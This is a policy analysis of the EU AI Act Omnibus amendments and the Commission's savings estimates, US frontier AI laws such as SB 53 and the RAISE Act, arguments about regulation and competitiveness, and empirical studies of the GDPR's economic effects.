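The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. A system must be accurate and robust, for example, but the Act doesn't tell the maker of a CV-sorting tool which tests to run. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Firms don't have to use the standards, but regulators presume that a firm following them complies with the law. In some cases the firm can then assess its own product instead of paying an outside body.

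The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which left less than a year before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. National governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but many hadn't done so, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis published with the proposal. Those authorities have to approve the outside bodies that certify some products, so a manufacturer with a compliant product could find nobody to certify it. The Commission also still had about a dozen sets of guidelines to finish, including the one on which systems count as high-risk.

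In a public consultation that ran from April to June 2025, companies developing AI most often named the lack of standards, guidance and other tools as their main obstacle (62 replies), followed by uncertainty about which rules applied to them (52). Organisations that use AI gave the same two answers in the same order. In September the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered a question about their difficulties, 75% mentioned ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% mentioned the late standards.

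Small firms had a somewhat different complaint. The Commission asked a panel of them about the AI Act, and 30% said their greatest difficulty was uncertainty about what the law covered and which rules applied. Another 18% named access to standards and guidance, and 8% named bureaucratic hurdles or duplication. A delay would prolong the first group's uncertainty. A clear answer about whether the law covers them would help, and the Commission can provide that without changing the law.

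These surveys are small, with 106 replies to the panel and 44 to the AI Pact survey, and the respondents chose to take part. Those limits would seriously weaken any estimate of how many European firms have a problem. They matter less to the Commission's case, because its central facts are the missed deadlines, which nobody disputes.

The consultations gave little support to the growth argument. According to the Commission, respondents from every group wanted targeted changes and "no significant overhaul of the AI Act", because they valued legal certainty. Companies that had spent money preparing for the Act had reason to want it kept roughly as it was.

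### What the Commission counted

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) projects savings of between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. The staff document shows the calculation, which has five parts:

| Change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Replace firms' duty to ensure staff understand AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
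| Tie the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards | 34% × (€200 million to €600 million) | €68 million to €204 million |
| Move supervision of some systems to the Commission's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Reduce paperwork for firms just above the small-business limit | 1,250 firms × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| Stop registering systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |

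The largest item comes from a rule that applies to every provider and deployer of AI, not only those with high-risk systems. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The Commission counted 1.65 million EU enterprises with ten or more employees, took the 13.5% that use AI, and assumed that each of those would save €1,000 a year. These savings account for three quarters of the total at the low end and about half at the high end.

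The Commission's €1,000 figure is close to a guess. In the AI Pact survey, 36% of respondents put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% put it between €10,000 and €50,000. The Commission chose a much lower figure, reasoning that large firms were overrepresented in the survey and that many companies would train their staff anyway. Both reasons are sensible, but they would support €500 or €2,000 just as well, which would make the saving €111 million or €446 million respectively.

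The 34% in the second row has an even thinner basis. The Commission asked AI Pact companies how much more compliance would cost without standards. One in five expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. The rest couldn't say. Taking 80% for the top group and the midpoint for the others gives

0.20 × 80% + 0.1333 × 65% + 0.2667 × 35% ≈ 34%

but only if the 40% who gave no figure count as expecting no increase. If they are left out, the average is about 57%. On this point the Commission was cautious, whether or not it meant to be. But with 44 respondents in the whole survey, percentages like 13.33 and 26.67 are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question. So at most 18 companies gave the figures behind a saving of up to €204 million a year.

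The Commission then applied the 34% to the range of €200 million to €600 million for total compliance and verification costs in its 2021 assessment of the original AI Act proposal. It lists the result as a recurring annual saving, but firms save this money only while the rules would otherwise apply without standards.

The Commission writes that because most of the AI Act didn't yet apply, "there are no reliable calculations for compliance costs." Its chapter on the Act bases its estimates of savings entirely on surveys, official statistics, wage data and the 2021 assessment. It uses no estimates from the GDPR and cites no study of venture capital, apps or data storage.

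The savings are also tiny compared with the problem that Draghi describes. The EU economy produces around €18 trillion a year, so €433 million is about 0.002% of it. The amendment may do little for growth, or administrative costs may miss most of the harm because they leave out companies that the rules deter people from founding. The Commission's figures aren't enough to establish which explanation is right.

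The publicized figures were larger and less clear. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) advertised up to €5 billion in savings by 2029 from the whole digital package, which included separate changes to data and cybersecurity law, plus €150 billion a year from a proposed digital identity for businesses. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* added the two together, though the first is a total over several years and the second is annual. It also credited €225 million a year to simplified documentation for smaller firms, but that figure appears to be the sum of the training and paperwork rows in the table, and 99% of it comes from training.

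### No impact assessment

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal that compares the costs and benefits of several options. It didn't publish one for these amendments, arguing that they were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, contrasts this with the Commission's own guidelines, which require an assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options. Here it had a choice about when the high-risk rules would start. The Commission wanted a movable date, 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Critics preferred fixed dates. With a movable date, firms are more likely to have the tools before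 the rules apply, but they can't plan around it. Fixed dates let them plan but might arrive before the standards do. Companies also help to write the standards, so a movable date could reward them for being slow.

Member states weighed this choice in their comments in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Denmark and Ireland favoured fixed dates. Estonia asked the drafters to specify which "implementation challenges" the law was meant to address, because the text was hard to follow for anyone who hadn't worked with the AI Act. Estonia also opposed shifting the training duty from companies to governments, arguing that AI literacy is necessary for competitiveness. The Commission had counted this change as its largest saving.

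Garicano and his co-authors propose six reforms, one of which would make cost-benefit analysis part of the whole legislative process, including for amendments. The EU amended the AI Act in the name of competitiveness without that kind of analysis, so they should have been unhappy with the procedure.

### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. The text delays the high-risk rules to fixed dates. Those for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

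Some of the legislators' changes added restrictions that the Commission hadn't proposed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a new ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators also gave providers of systems already on the market a three-month grace period to mark AI-generated content, half of what the Commission had suggested. But they removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, and the Commission will instead set AI requirements for it under the existing machinery law.

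The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, even though the 40-odd chief executives had asked the EU to suspend them. These include the extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, the part of the AI Act closest to the American frontier laws. The readiness argument was weaker for these duties, because developers already had a code of practice to follow and most of the major ones had signed it. The EU also expanded the AI Office's responsibilities to cover many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus therefore delayed the high-risk rules but was not a retreat on frontier models, so American commentators who describe it as Europe's retreat from AI regulation are only partly right.

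### Objections from both sides

Before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions asked it in an open letter to halt any attempt to reopen the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital rights laws. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, later argued that the changes went well beyond the "targeted" ones the Commission had promised. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the wider package for making substantive changes without properly assessing their effects, and calls the savings projections "overly simplistic" and one-sided.

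The tables support the charge of one-sidedness. The Commission estimated how much companies would save by no longer having to provide training, but not the value of what their employees would have learned. It acknowledged that postponing the high-risk rules could delay the protection of fundamental rights, and judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly. It did not estimate how many job applicants or borrowers a faulty system might wrongly reject in the meantime. That estimate would be difficult to make, but the training costs were also difficult to estimate.

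The critics have a weaker case against the delay itself. The standards were missing, and a company can reasonably object to investing in compliance before it knows what compliance requires. Consumer groups replied that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance at all, which is plausible, particularly if companies come to expect a second delay. The Commission also didn't show why the delay for sensitive uses should be 16 months rather than, say, eight.

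In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes do too little, calling them "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time. The Commission largely agrees with her on the facts but sees them as a point in the amendments' favour. It assured legislators that the substantive requirements for high-risk systems would not change.

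The value of a delay to a firm depends on how heavily the firm discounts future costs. If a rule costs the same amount every year forever, delaying it by 16 months reduces the present value of the cost by about 6% at a discount rate of 5%. At 20%, which is closer to what a venture-backed start-up might use, the reduction is about 22%. That is a useful saving, but a founder deciding whether to build a recruitment tool for sale in 2028 still faces nearly the full burden. If the growth argument is right about high-risk rules, the Omnibus mostly postponed the damage they would do.

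Meyers takes a position between these camps. He wants the EU to simplify its rules and give companies better guidance, but he warns that deregulating could lead to more fragmentation as national governments pass their own AI laws. That risk is a reason to keep the AI Act, although American opponents of state AI laws cite the same risk to argue for overriding the states.

### Which changes need evidence from the GDPR

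The delay is justified because the standards were late, which made the deadline unworkable. The GDPR's effect on European firms, including the estimated 26% fall in venture deals, has no bearing on that. Legislators also added the ban on sexual deepfakes for reasons unrelated to competitiveness. Centralising supervision in the AI Office does draw on experience with the GDPR, which national regulators have applied differently, but that lesson is about administration and doesn't depend on an estimate of lost investment.

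GDPR studies are more relevant to the lighter paperwork for medium-sized firms. By comparing how the GDPR affected firms of different sizes, researchers can test whether fixed compliance costs justify that relief. The studies are also somewhat relevant to the training duty, which was the part of the AI Act most like the GDPR because it applied to almost any organisation that used AI, however harmless the use. The Commission could have used GDPR studies for either change, but it didn't.

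The EU hasn't made the high-risk requirements themselves permanently lighter, which is the step that would depend most on such evidence. Raposo wants this change, and the manifesto's argument would also support it. The Commission has begun a wider "fitness check" of the combined effect of its digital laws and plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029. By then the high-risk rules for sensitive uses will have applied for between one and two years, and those for products for less time. There will still be far more data on the costs of the GDPR than on those of the AI Act.

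## The safety case: competitiveness objections do not defeat frontier rules

Supporters of frontier rules have three main replies to the argument that Europe's experience is a warning against such rules. Some deny that digital regulation caused Europe's lag. Others accept that regulation has costs, but say that frontier rules apply only to a few rich developers who can afford to comply. Others argue that safety rules make an industry more competitive, because customers buy technology they trust and because a disaster would hurt business more than compliance does.

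Politicians and companies often mix these replies, but each needs its own evidence. People who deny that regulation held Europe back have to explain what did. The reply about rich developers depends on what a particular law requires and who must comply. Anyone who says that safety rules pay for themselves has to show a gain in trust, sales or investment that exceeds the cost. A supporter of California's SB 53 could be wrong about what held Europe back and still be right that the law is cheap to comply with.

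### Other causes of Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives a detailed version of the denial in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She doesn't dispute the lag itself. By one count she cites, European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73%. She attributes the gap mainly to four things other than digital regulation:

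1. Europe's market is fragmented. Amazon could start by selling the same English-language books all over the US, but the EU has 24 official languages, as well as different tax and consumer laws.
2. European capital markets are shallow, so start-ups struggle to raise the money to grow.
3. Bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, which discourages people from taking risks.
4. Europe attracts less foreign talent. It has no single visa that lets an engineer from outside the EU work freely in all 27 countries, and its start-ups offer employees about half the stock options that American ones do.

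Bradford's best argument is about timing. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but the EU didn't adopt the GDPR until 2016, so the GDPR can't explain why Europe had produced nothing comparable by 2005. She points out that Europe regulated the digital economy lightly until about 2010. Its e-commerce law shielded platforms from liability much as American law did, and its other notable digital law, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, protected people's rights less strongly than the GDPR does.

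That is a good answer to Senator Cruz, who compared the American and European economies since the 1990s. It applies much less to companies founded after 2018, which are the ones that matter for the GDPR studies.

Regulation could still have had an effect alongside the four causes. Suppose Europe trails the US by 100 points on some index of technological strength, and that Bradford's causes account for 90 of those points and regulation for 10. Regulation would then do damage without being the main problem, so Bradford and her opponents would both be right. Bradford doesn't divide up the gap, and she says each cause's contribution is hard to measure. Researchers at the London School of Economics have tried to estimate regulation's share of the gap in research spending.

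Bradford's four causes also do not discredit the better GDPR studies. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of anything that stayed the same, and Europe had many languages and cautious investors in both 2017 and 2019. The causes would bias an estimate only if they changed around May 2018.

They could still make European results a poor guide to the US. A European start-up with access to few investors might not survive a compliance bill of €200,000, while an American one could raise the money. In that case, a similar law would do less damage in the US than it did in Europe.

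Bradford also argues that EU regulators have mainly targeted American giants, which have kept innovating. But those companies are the best able to pay for lawyers, so their success is weak evidence that start-ups can cope with the same rules. Bradford largely accepts this. She writes that the GDPR has imposed real costs on small technology companies, and she cites the same studies of apps and venture deals that the law's critics cite. She also notes that countries apply EU-wide rules differently. When a company pays for legal advice in several countries on a single EU law, it is therefore hard to separate the cost of regulation from the cost of fragmentation.

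Despite these concessions, she sometimes claims too much. In a March 2024 draft of the article, she calls the causal link between strict regulation and a weak technology industry "a perception, and not a reality." Her evidence supports her more modest claim that regulation alone doesn't explain the gap. She is more careful about AI rules, saying it is too early to draw firm conclusions about their effect on innovation.

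### A few rich developers

The sponsors of the two American frontier laws talk about who has to comply and how little the laws require that is new. They mostly don't discuss Europe's economy.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, presented the bill as a legal version of promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. According to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, it would put the companies on a "level playing field" without creating new liability for harm caused by AI, and they could redact what they publish to protect intellectual property. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act made a similar case in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). They stress that the act covers only the largest developers, and Senator Andrew Gounardes says innovation and safety "don't have to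 be at odds." New York's law is somewhat stricter than California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, and their fees pay for a new state office to enforce the law.

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he said that California had already "proven" it could regulate while its AI industry thrived. His evidence was weak because it predated the law. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from his office, cites the state's 32 of the top 50 AI companies and the Bay Area's share of global venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024, which was more than half. A year before signing SB 53, Newsom had vetoed Wiener's tougher bill, SB 1047, over fears that it would drive talent and investment elsewhere, as StateScoop reported. He evidently thought that some frontier rules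 could hurt California but that SB 53 wouldn't.

Anthropic had mixed feelings about the earlier bill but backed SB 53. Its stated reasons were that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, exempt smaller companies, and stop developers from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete (Anthropic, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition" (KQED, *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

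There is some tension between these reasons. If every developer would publish a safety plan anyway, the law adds almost no cost but also has almost no effect. It becomes useful when a developer under pressure wants to drop its plan, which is also when complying starts to cost that developer something. Supporters can reasonably say that the cost is low today and that the law is insurance against worse behaviour later. But they can't assume the cost will stay this low once the law requires developers to do things they otherwise wouldn't.

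OpenAI was more sceptical. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, warned Newsom against state rules that duplicate federal and international ones. In his letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He compared the danger to the effects of California's environmental review law, which many people blame for the state's housing shortage, and said that inconsistent rules would help Chinese companies.

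The letter supports much of the sponsors' case. Lehane wrote that the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a company that followed the code would already be doing much of what California might require. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI proposed exempting small developers, which SB 53 largely does. Both companies had a commercial interest in what they asked for, since Anthropic favoured rules it already followed and OpenAI wanted credit for commitments it had already made.

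### Would start-ups pay anyway?

Opponents of the RAISE Act said small firms would suffer despite the bill's narrow scope. In June 2025 City & State New York (2025) reported on a memo from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. The coalition supported rules for "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but said New York's bills went far beyond that. The network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* argues that start-ups would face the same burdens as the largest companies because of how the bill counted training costs towards a $100 million threshold. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said the bill would harm start-ups while "favoring established AI players," according to MeriTalk's *New York's AI Legislation Sparks Industry Backlash*.

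New York has since changed the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended law defines a large frontier developer as one that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. This answers most of the complaint that start-ups would have to comply directly.

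The argument from narrow scope doesn't answer the complaint of the AI Alliance, an open-source group, about start-ups that never train a frontier model. Many of them build products on large open models that other companies release for free. The Alliance argued that the original bill would in practice ban such releases in New York, and that the start-ups would then lose the models they depend on. This is the most serious objection to the argument, but its force depends on whether developers would stop releasing open models. A duty to publish a safety plan gives them much less reason to stop than a ban on releasing models judged too risky.

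Some opponents objected to having state laws at all. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an advertisement that RAISE would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." The same article described the governor's attempt to rewrite the bill to resemble SB 53, which would make state rules more consistent.

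The argument that a rule binds only a few very large companies holds for SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the AI Act's extra duties on the most capable models. It doesn't hold for the AI Act as a whole, because the Act's high-risk rules also bind employers that merely use a CV-sorting tool.

Narrow scope also doesn't answer the argument about China. The few companies that frontier rules cover are the ones leading the race, so a long delay could matter a great deal, however rich they are. The two state laws require plans and reports, which are unlikely to cause a long delay. In September 2026, senators discussed a power to block releases, which would cover just as few companies but could delay them far more.

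### Abiri's case against racing

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law, challenges the argument about China in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He describes a doctrine he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that the doctrine makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows developers down enough to matter, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

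Abiri's evidence that leads don't last is fairly good. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, the best American model was rated 9.3% above the best Chinese model in January 2024, enough to win roughly 65% of votes between the two. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%, enough to win roughly 53%. On MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, although by then leading models scored too high for the test to distinguish them well. The gaps narrowed even though the US had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China throughout. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication of models, and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

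If leads in AI last only months, deregulation gives a country only a few months' advantage. But safety rules in one country have the same problem. Suppose California's law stops an American developer from releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer abroad releases an equally capable one five months later. The law has then provided five months of protection. Abiri describes deregulation as accepting permanent risks in exchange for temporary benefits, but if he is right about how fast AI spreads, the benefits of national safety rules are also temporary unless other countries adopt them too.

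Abiri's evidence that regulation doesn't slow companies down is much weaker. On the GDPR he relies on Bradford, so the two articles don't count as separate support. Most of his other examples compare the wrong things:

| Abiri's evidence | What it compares |
|---|---|
| The UK's financial regulator authorised firms 40% faster if they tested products under its supervision | One regulatory procedure with the same regulator's usual one |
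| Median review times for new drugs in the US fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 | A reformed regulator with its slower past |
| IBM cleared data for use about 60% faster after adopting data standards | A company's own practice before and after a voluntary change |
| 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of market growth | Nothing; it is a survey of opinion about digital assets |
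| California's zero-emission rules helped to create Tesla | Nothing; it is one successful company |

The British and American figures show that some regulators are faster than others. That is useful when designing a law, but opponents of AI rules want to know how regulation compares with no regulation. Abiri also reports that firms that completed the British tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but firms good enough to complete the tests would probably have attracted more investment anyway.

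He introduces the investor survey as "early data from AI-specific regulation", but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. The Tesla example is a poor comparison for a different reason. California made other carmakers sell zero-emission cars or buy credits from companies that did, which brought Tesla paying customers. A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't bring anyone customers in that way.

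He also writes that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation," citing an analysis of 58 studies. In a footnote, he describes the finding as about productivity, and in another he cites a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. He claims in the abstract that investment flows towards regulated markets. That is hard to reconcile with private investors having put far more money into AI in the US than in the EU, although the gap doesn't show that regulation drove investment away.

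Abiri includes evidence against his own view. He reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. He also notes that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed its security. He cites this to show that China regulates AI too, which is a fair reply to people who think Chinese developers face no rules. But the rule also delayed Baidu by about as long as the leads he describes.

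Finally, he argues that deregulation threatens security by making cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, spreading the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and, in the long term, encouraging developers to release systems that nobody can control. Frontier rules mostly target the later dangers. Some of his remedies for the near-term dangers, such as disclosure duties and checks on where content came from, would apply to many more companies, so he can't defend them on the grounds that they cover only a few.

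Abiri concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. Most of his opponents could accept that. Even the White House doesn't put speed ahead of every safeguard, since it wants compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Refuting the view that speed always comes first still leaves open whether a particular rule is worth the delay it causes.

### Do rules make people trust AI?

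Regulation could plausibly increase sales by increasing trust. A hospital that can't tell a safe diagnostic tool from a dangerous one may buy neither, so a rule that keeps the dangerous one off the market could help the maker of the safe one. The AI Action Plan makes a related point when it attributes slow adoption partly to a lack of clear standards.

Supporters usually assert this effect rather than measure it. In the release from Wiener's office, a representative of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says that Americans need to trust AI for the country to win the AI race, and the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, says that guardrails "supercharge" innovation. Bradford quotes the European Commission's prediction that mistrust would slow AI development, and Microsoft's argument that American companies would lose their customers' trust under weak privacy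 laws. She points out that Microsoft can say this more easily because it doesn't depend on targeted advertising.

The GDPR offers a test of the first half of the claim. In *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* (2021), Paul Bauer and colleagues surveyed the same people in Germany around the time the law took effect, and ran an experiment that gave some participants information about it. Neither gave evidence that the GDPR had increased trust in organisations that collect data. The study covered one country over a short period, and trust might grow slowly as people see regulators punish offenders. But the GDPR put a consent banner in front of almost everyone who used the internet. If it didn't raise trust noticeably, a safety plan on a developer's website probably won't do so by itself.

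*How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* (2022) reports a more discouraging experiment on AI rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, conducted it with three colleagues. From a sample of more than a thousand American managers, they showed some information about possible AI regulations. Those managers attached more importance to safety, privacy and discrimination, but they also intended to adopt less AI. Bradford's draft cites the experiment where she suggests that regulation could lead more consumers to adopt AI. She allows that regulation may hinder adoption at first, but doesn't mention that these managers planned to adopt less.

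The experiment measured intentions, and the managers may have expected their own companies to pay for compliance. Frontier rules put the duties on the developer, so a company that only uses a chatbot has less reason to be put off. The result therefore counts more against the high-risk rules than against SB 53. Still, two studies are limited evidence, and neither found the benefit that supporters describe.

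The argument that regulation prevents disasters draws on a longer history. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) credit increasingly strict regulation with making flying safer. A passenger in the US or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure in 1959, compared with 1 in 29 million in the US or EU in recent years. Regulation surely helped, but so did better engines, radar and flight simulators, and comparing 1959 with today can't separate their effects. Crediting regulation on the basis of that comparison is the same mistake as blaming the GDPR for everything that happened in Europe after 2018.

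Eguiluz and colleagues are careless elsewhere too. They say that a court ruling against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, ultimately led the government to resign, but it resigned over a separate scandal about childcare benefits. They also define innovation as responsible innovation. By that definition, a harmful product isn't an innovation, so a rule that blocks it can't reduce innovation, regardless of the evidence.

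A better economic argument for the same conclusion is that one company's accident can hurt its whole industry. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all of its reactors, although none of them had failed. The owner of the Japanese plant didn't pay for the German companies' losses. Similarly, an AI developer that skips a safety test keeps the profit from an early release, but if a disaster follows, every developer could lose customers or the freedom to operate. Each developer therefore has less reason to be careful than would be best for the industry's own profits, and a rule that binds all of them could leave the industry better off.

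For that to happen, the rule has to make a disaster less likely without costing more than it saves. Nuclear power is a warning about cost, since critics of regulation blame safety rules for much of the expense of building reactors in the US.

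## Did the GDPR reduce investment, data use and innovation?

The case for treating the GDPR as a warning starts from the claim that it caused the losses economists attribute to it. The main studies measure how much data firms store and process, how many deals venture investors make, how much firms earn, and how much of their new products they sell.

In his 2023 review, Johnson concluded that the GDPR mostly hurt firms, especially small ones and those that depend on data. He also warned that the evidence is limited because there is no clean comparison group, compliance and enforcement were uneven, and people who use their right under the law to refuse tracking disappear from much of the data that researchers use.

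### Data storage and computing

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from Microsoft's cloud platform, where firms rent storage and processing power, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. Besides the 26% gap in stored data, they found that two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms did 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend.

European firms still increased their use of the cloud. Demand for cloud services in Europe quadrupled between the second quarters of 2018 and 2022. With a 26% reduction, a firm that would have increased its stored data from 100 terabytes to 200 would instead have increased it to 148.

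The economists then asked how much the price of data would have to rise to make firms behave this way. Storage fell more than computing, so the amount of data stored per unit of computing fell by about 13% (0.74 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.87). The economists found that firms can't easily make up for missing data by computing more, so it would take a large price rise to cause that shift. In their February 2026 revision, Demirer and colleagues estimate the rise at 22%, slightly above the 20% that Draghi quoted.

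Draghi didn't quote their estimate that this raises firms' total costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Data is a small part of most firms' costs. If it makes up 1% of a firm's costs, a 22% increase in its price raises the total by 0.22%.

Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reject the 20% estimate altogether. They point out that the GDPR regulates all processing of personal data, including computing. If it made storage and computing more expensive in the same proportion, the increase wouldn't show up in the ratio between them. They also doubt that price is the main obstacle. Surveys and case studies suggest that firms hold back because they believe the law forbids what they want to do, or can't tell whether it does.

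The objection about storage is slightly overstated. A firm has to protect the data it keeps, find it when a customer asks for a copy and delete it on request, even if the firm never analyses it. Storage may therefore have become more expensive relative to computing. But the economists assumed the law had this effect rather than observing it, and the 22% figure depends on that assumption.

Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt that the GDPR caused the gap in cloud use. The largest reductions were among manufacturers, which stored 40% less data and did 32% less computing. Software and service firms cut back much less, which is strange for a privacy law because they mostly handle more personal data than manufacturers do. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that the AI boom could explain the gap instead. Investment in AI more than doubled in the US between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe,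 so American firms might have bought more cloud services regardless of privacy law.

The AI boom doesn't explain the figures well either. It should have widened the gap in computing at least as much as the gap in storage, and affected software firms before manufacturers.

The timing of the effect doesn't settle whether the GDPR caused it. A chart in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU’s Data Privacy Requirements* shows the effect growing almost in a straight line, to about 35% seven quarters after the law took effect. Slow compliance would produce this pattern, but so would any other gradual divergence between Europe and America. A sudden break in May 2018 would have been easier to attribute to the GDPR.

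### Venture deals

The best-known estimate is Jia, Jin and Wagman's 26% fall in monthly venture deals relative to the US. If the GDPR changed the number of American deals too, how badly this distorts the estimate depends on the size of the American market. Suppose Europe would have had 100 deals without the GDPR, and has 90 with it, so the true loss is 10%:

| What happens in the US | US deals without the GDPR | US deals with it | Estimated European loss |
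|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 lost deals move to a US market of equal size | 100 | 110 | 18% |
| The 10 lost deals move to a US market three times as large | 300 | 310 | 13% |
| The GDPR also puts off investors in American firms | 300 | 291 | 7% |

In the first row, Europe's benchmark is 110 deals, and the 90 actual deals are 18% below that. In the second row, the same 10 deals are a much smaller share of the American market, so they add little to the growth Europe appears to have missed.

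This also limits how much diverted deals could have inflated the 26% estimate. If the American market was three times the size of the European one, and every lost European deal moved to America, the true European loss would still be about 21%. Diversion alone can't explain the result unless the comparison market is small.

There is some evidence of spillovers in both directions. A follow-up paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman found that foreign investors withdrew from EU start-ups more than local ones did. A newer paper by the same economists, described in *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), found a fall in deals led by American investors, again mainly in young or data-driven firms. Some of those investors presumably spent the money at home, which would make the 26% too high. But Johnson reports a small fall in deals for American app start-ups relative to American business-software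 start-ups. If the GDPR caused that, some of the American comparison group lost deals too, and the 26% is too low.

The best evidence that the GDPR reduced deals is the pattern among European firms. Deals fell most for young firms, those that use a lot of data, those that sell to consumers, and those in health and finance. They also fell more in countries where firms considered the privacy regulator strict. There is no obvious reason why an ordinary European slump would produce this pattern. The measure of strictness is old, from a 2008 survey, but the relationship holds after accounting for national income.

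Martin and von Grafenstein accept the venture studies more readily than the cloud study, although a boom in American AI investment could bias both kinds of study. Jia, Jin and Wagman's results partly address this concern, because their estimate is larger when they compare the EU with the rest of the world, and an American boom can't explain that.

The average size of a deal also fell, by up to 33.8% according to Martin and von Grafenstein, so the total amount invested probably fell along with the number of deals. No one knows how long this lasted. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021 and has declined since, but interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and no one has separated the GDPR's effect on the later decline from the effect of higher interest rates.

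### Profits and sales

Johnson describes a study by the economists Heli Koski and Nelli Valmari, who compared the profit margins of nearly 267,000 European and American firms from 2014 to 2018. Across the full sample, they found no statistically significant effect from the GDPR, meaning that any difference could have been due to chance. In data-intensive industries, such as information services and banking, they attributed a 1.9% fall in margins to the GDPR.

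The only year of data after the change was 2018, and the GDPR applied for seven months of it. Firms were then paying one-off costs, such as redesigning databases, so the long-run effect could be smaller. It could also be larger if the restrictions on using data took time to affect sales. The US cut its corporate tax rate in January 2018, so comparing after-tax margins would make European firms look worse for a reason unrelated to privacy.

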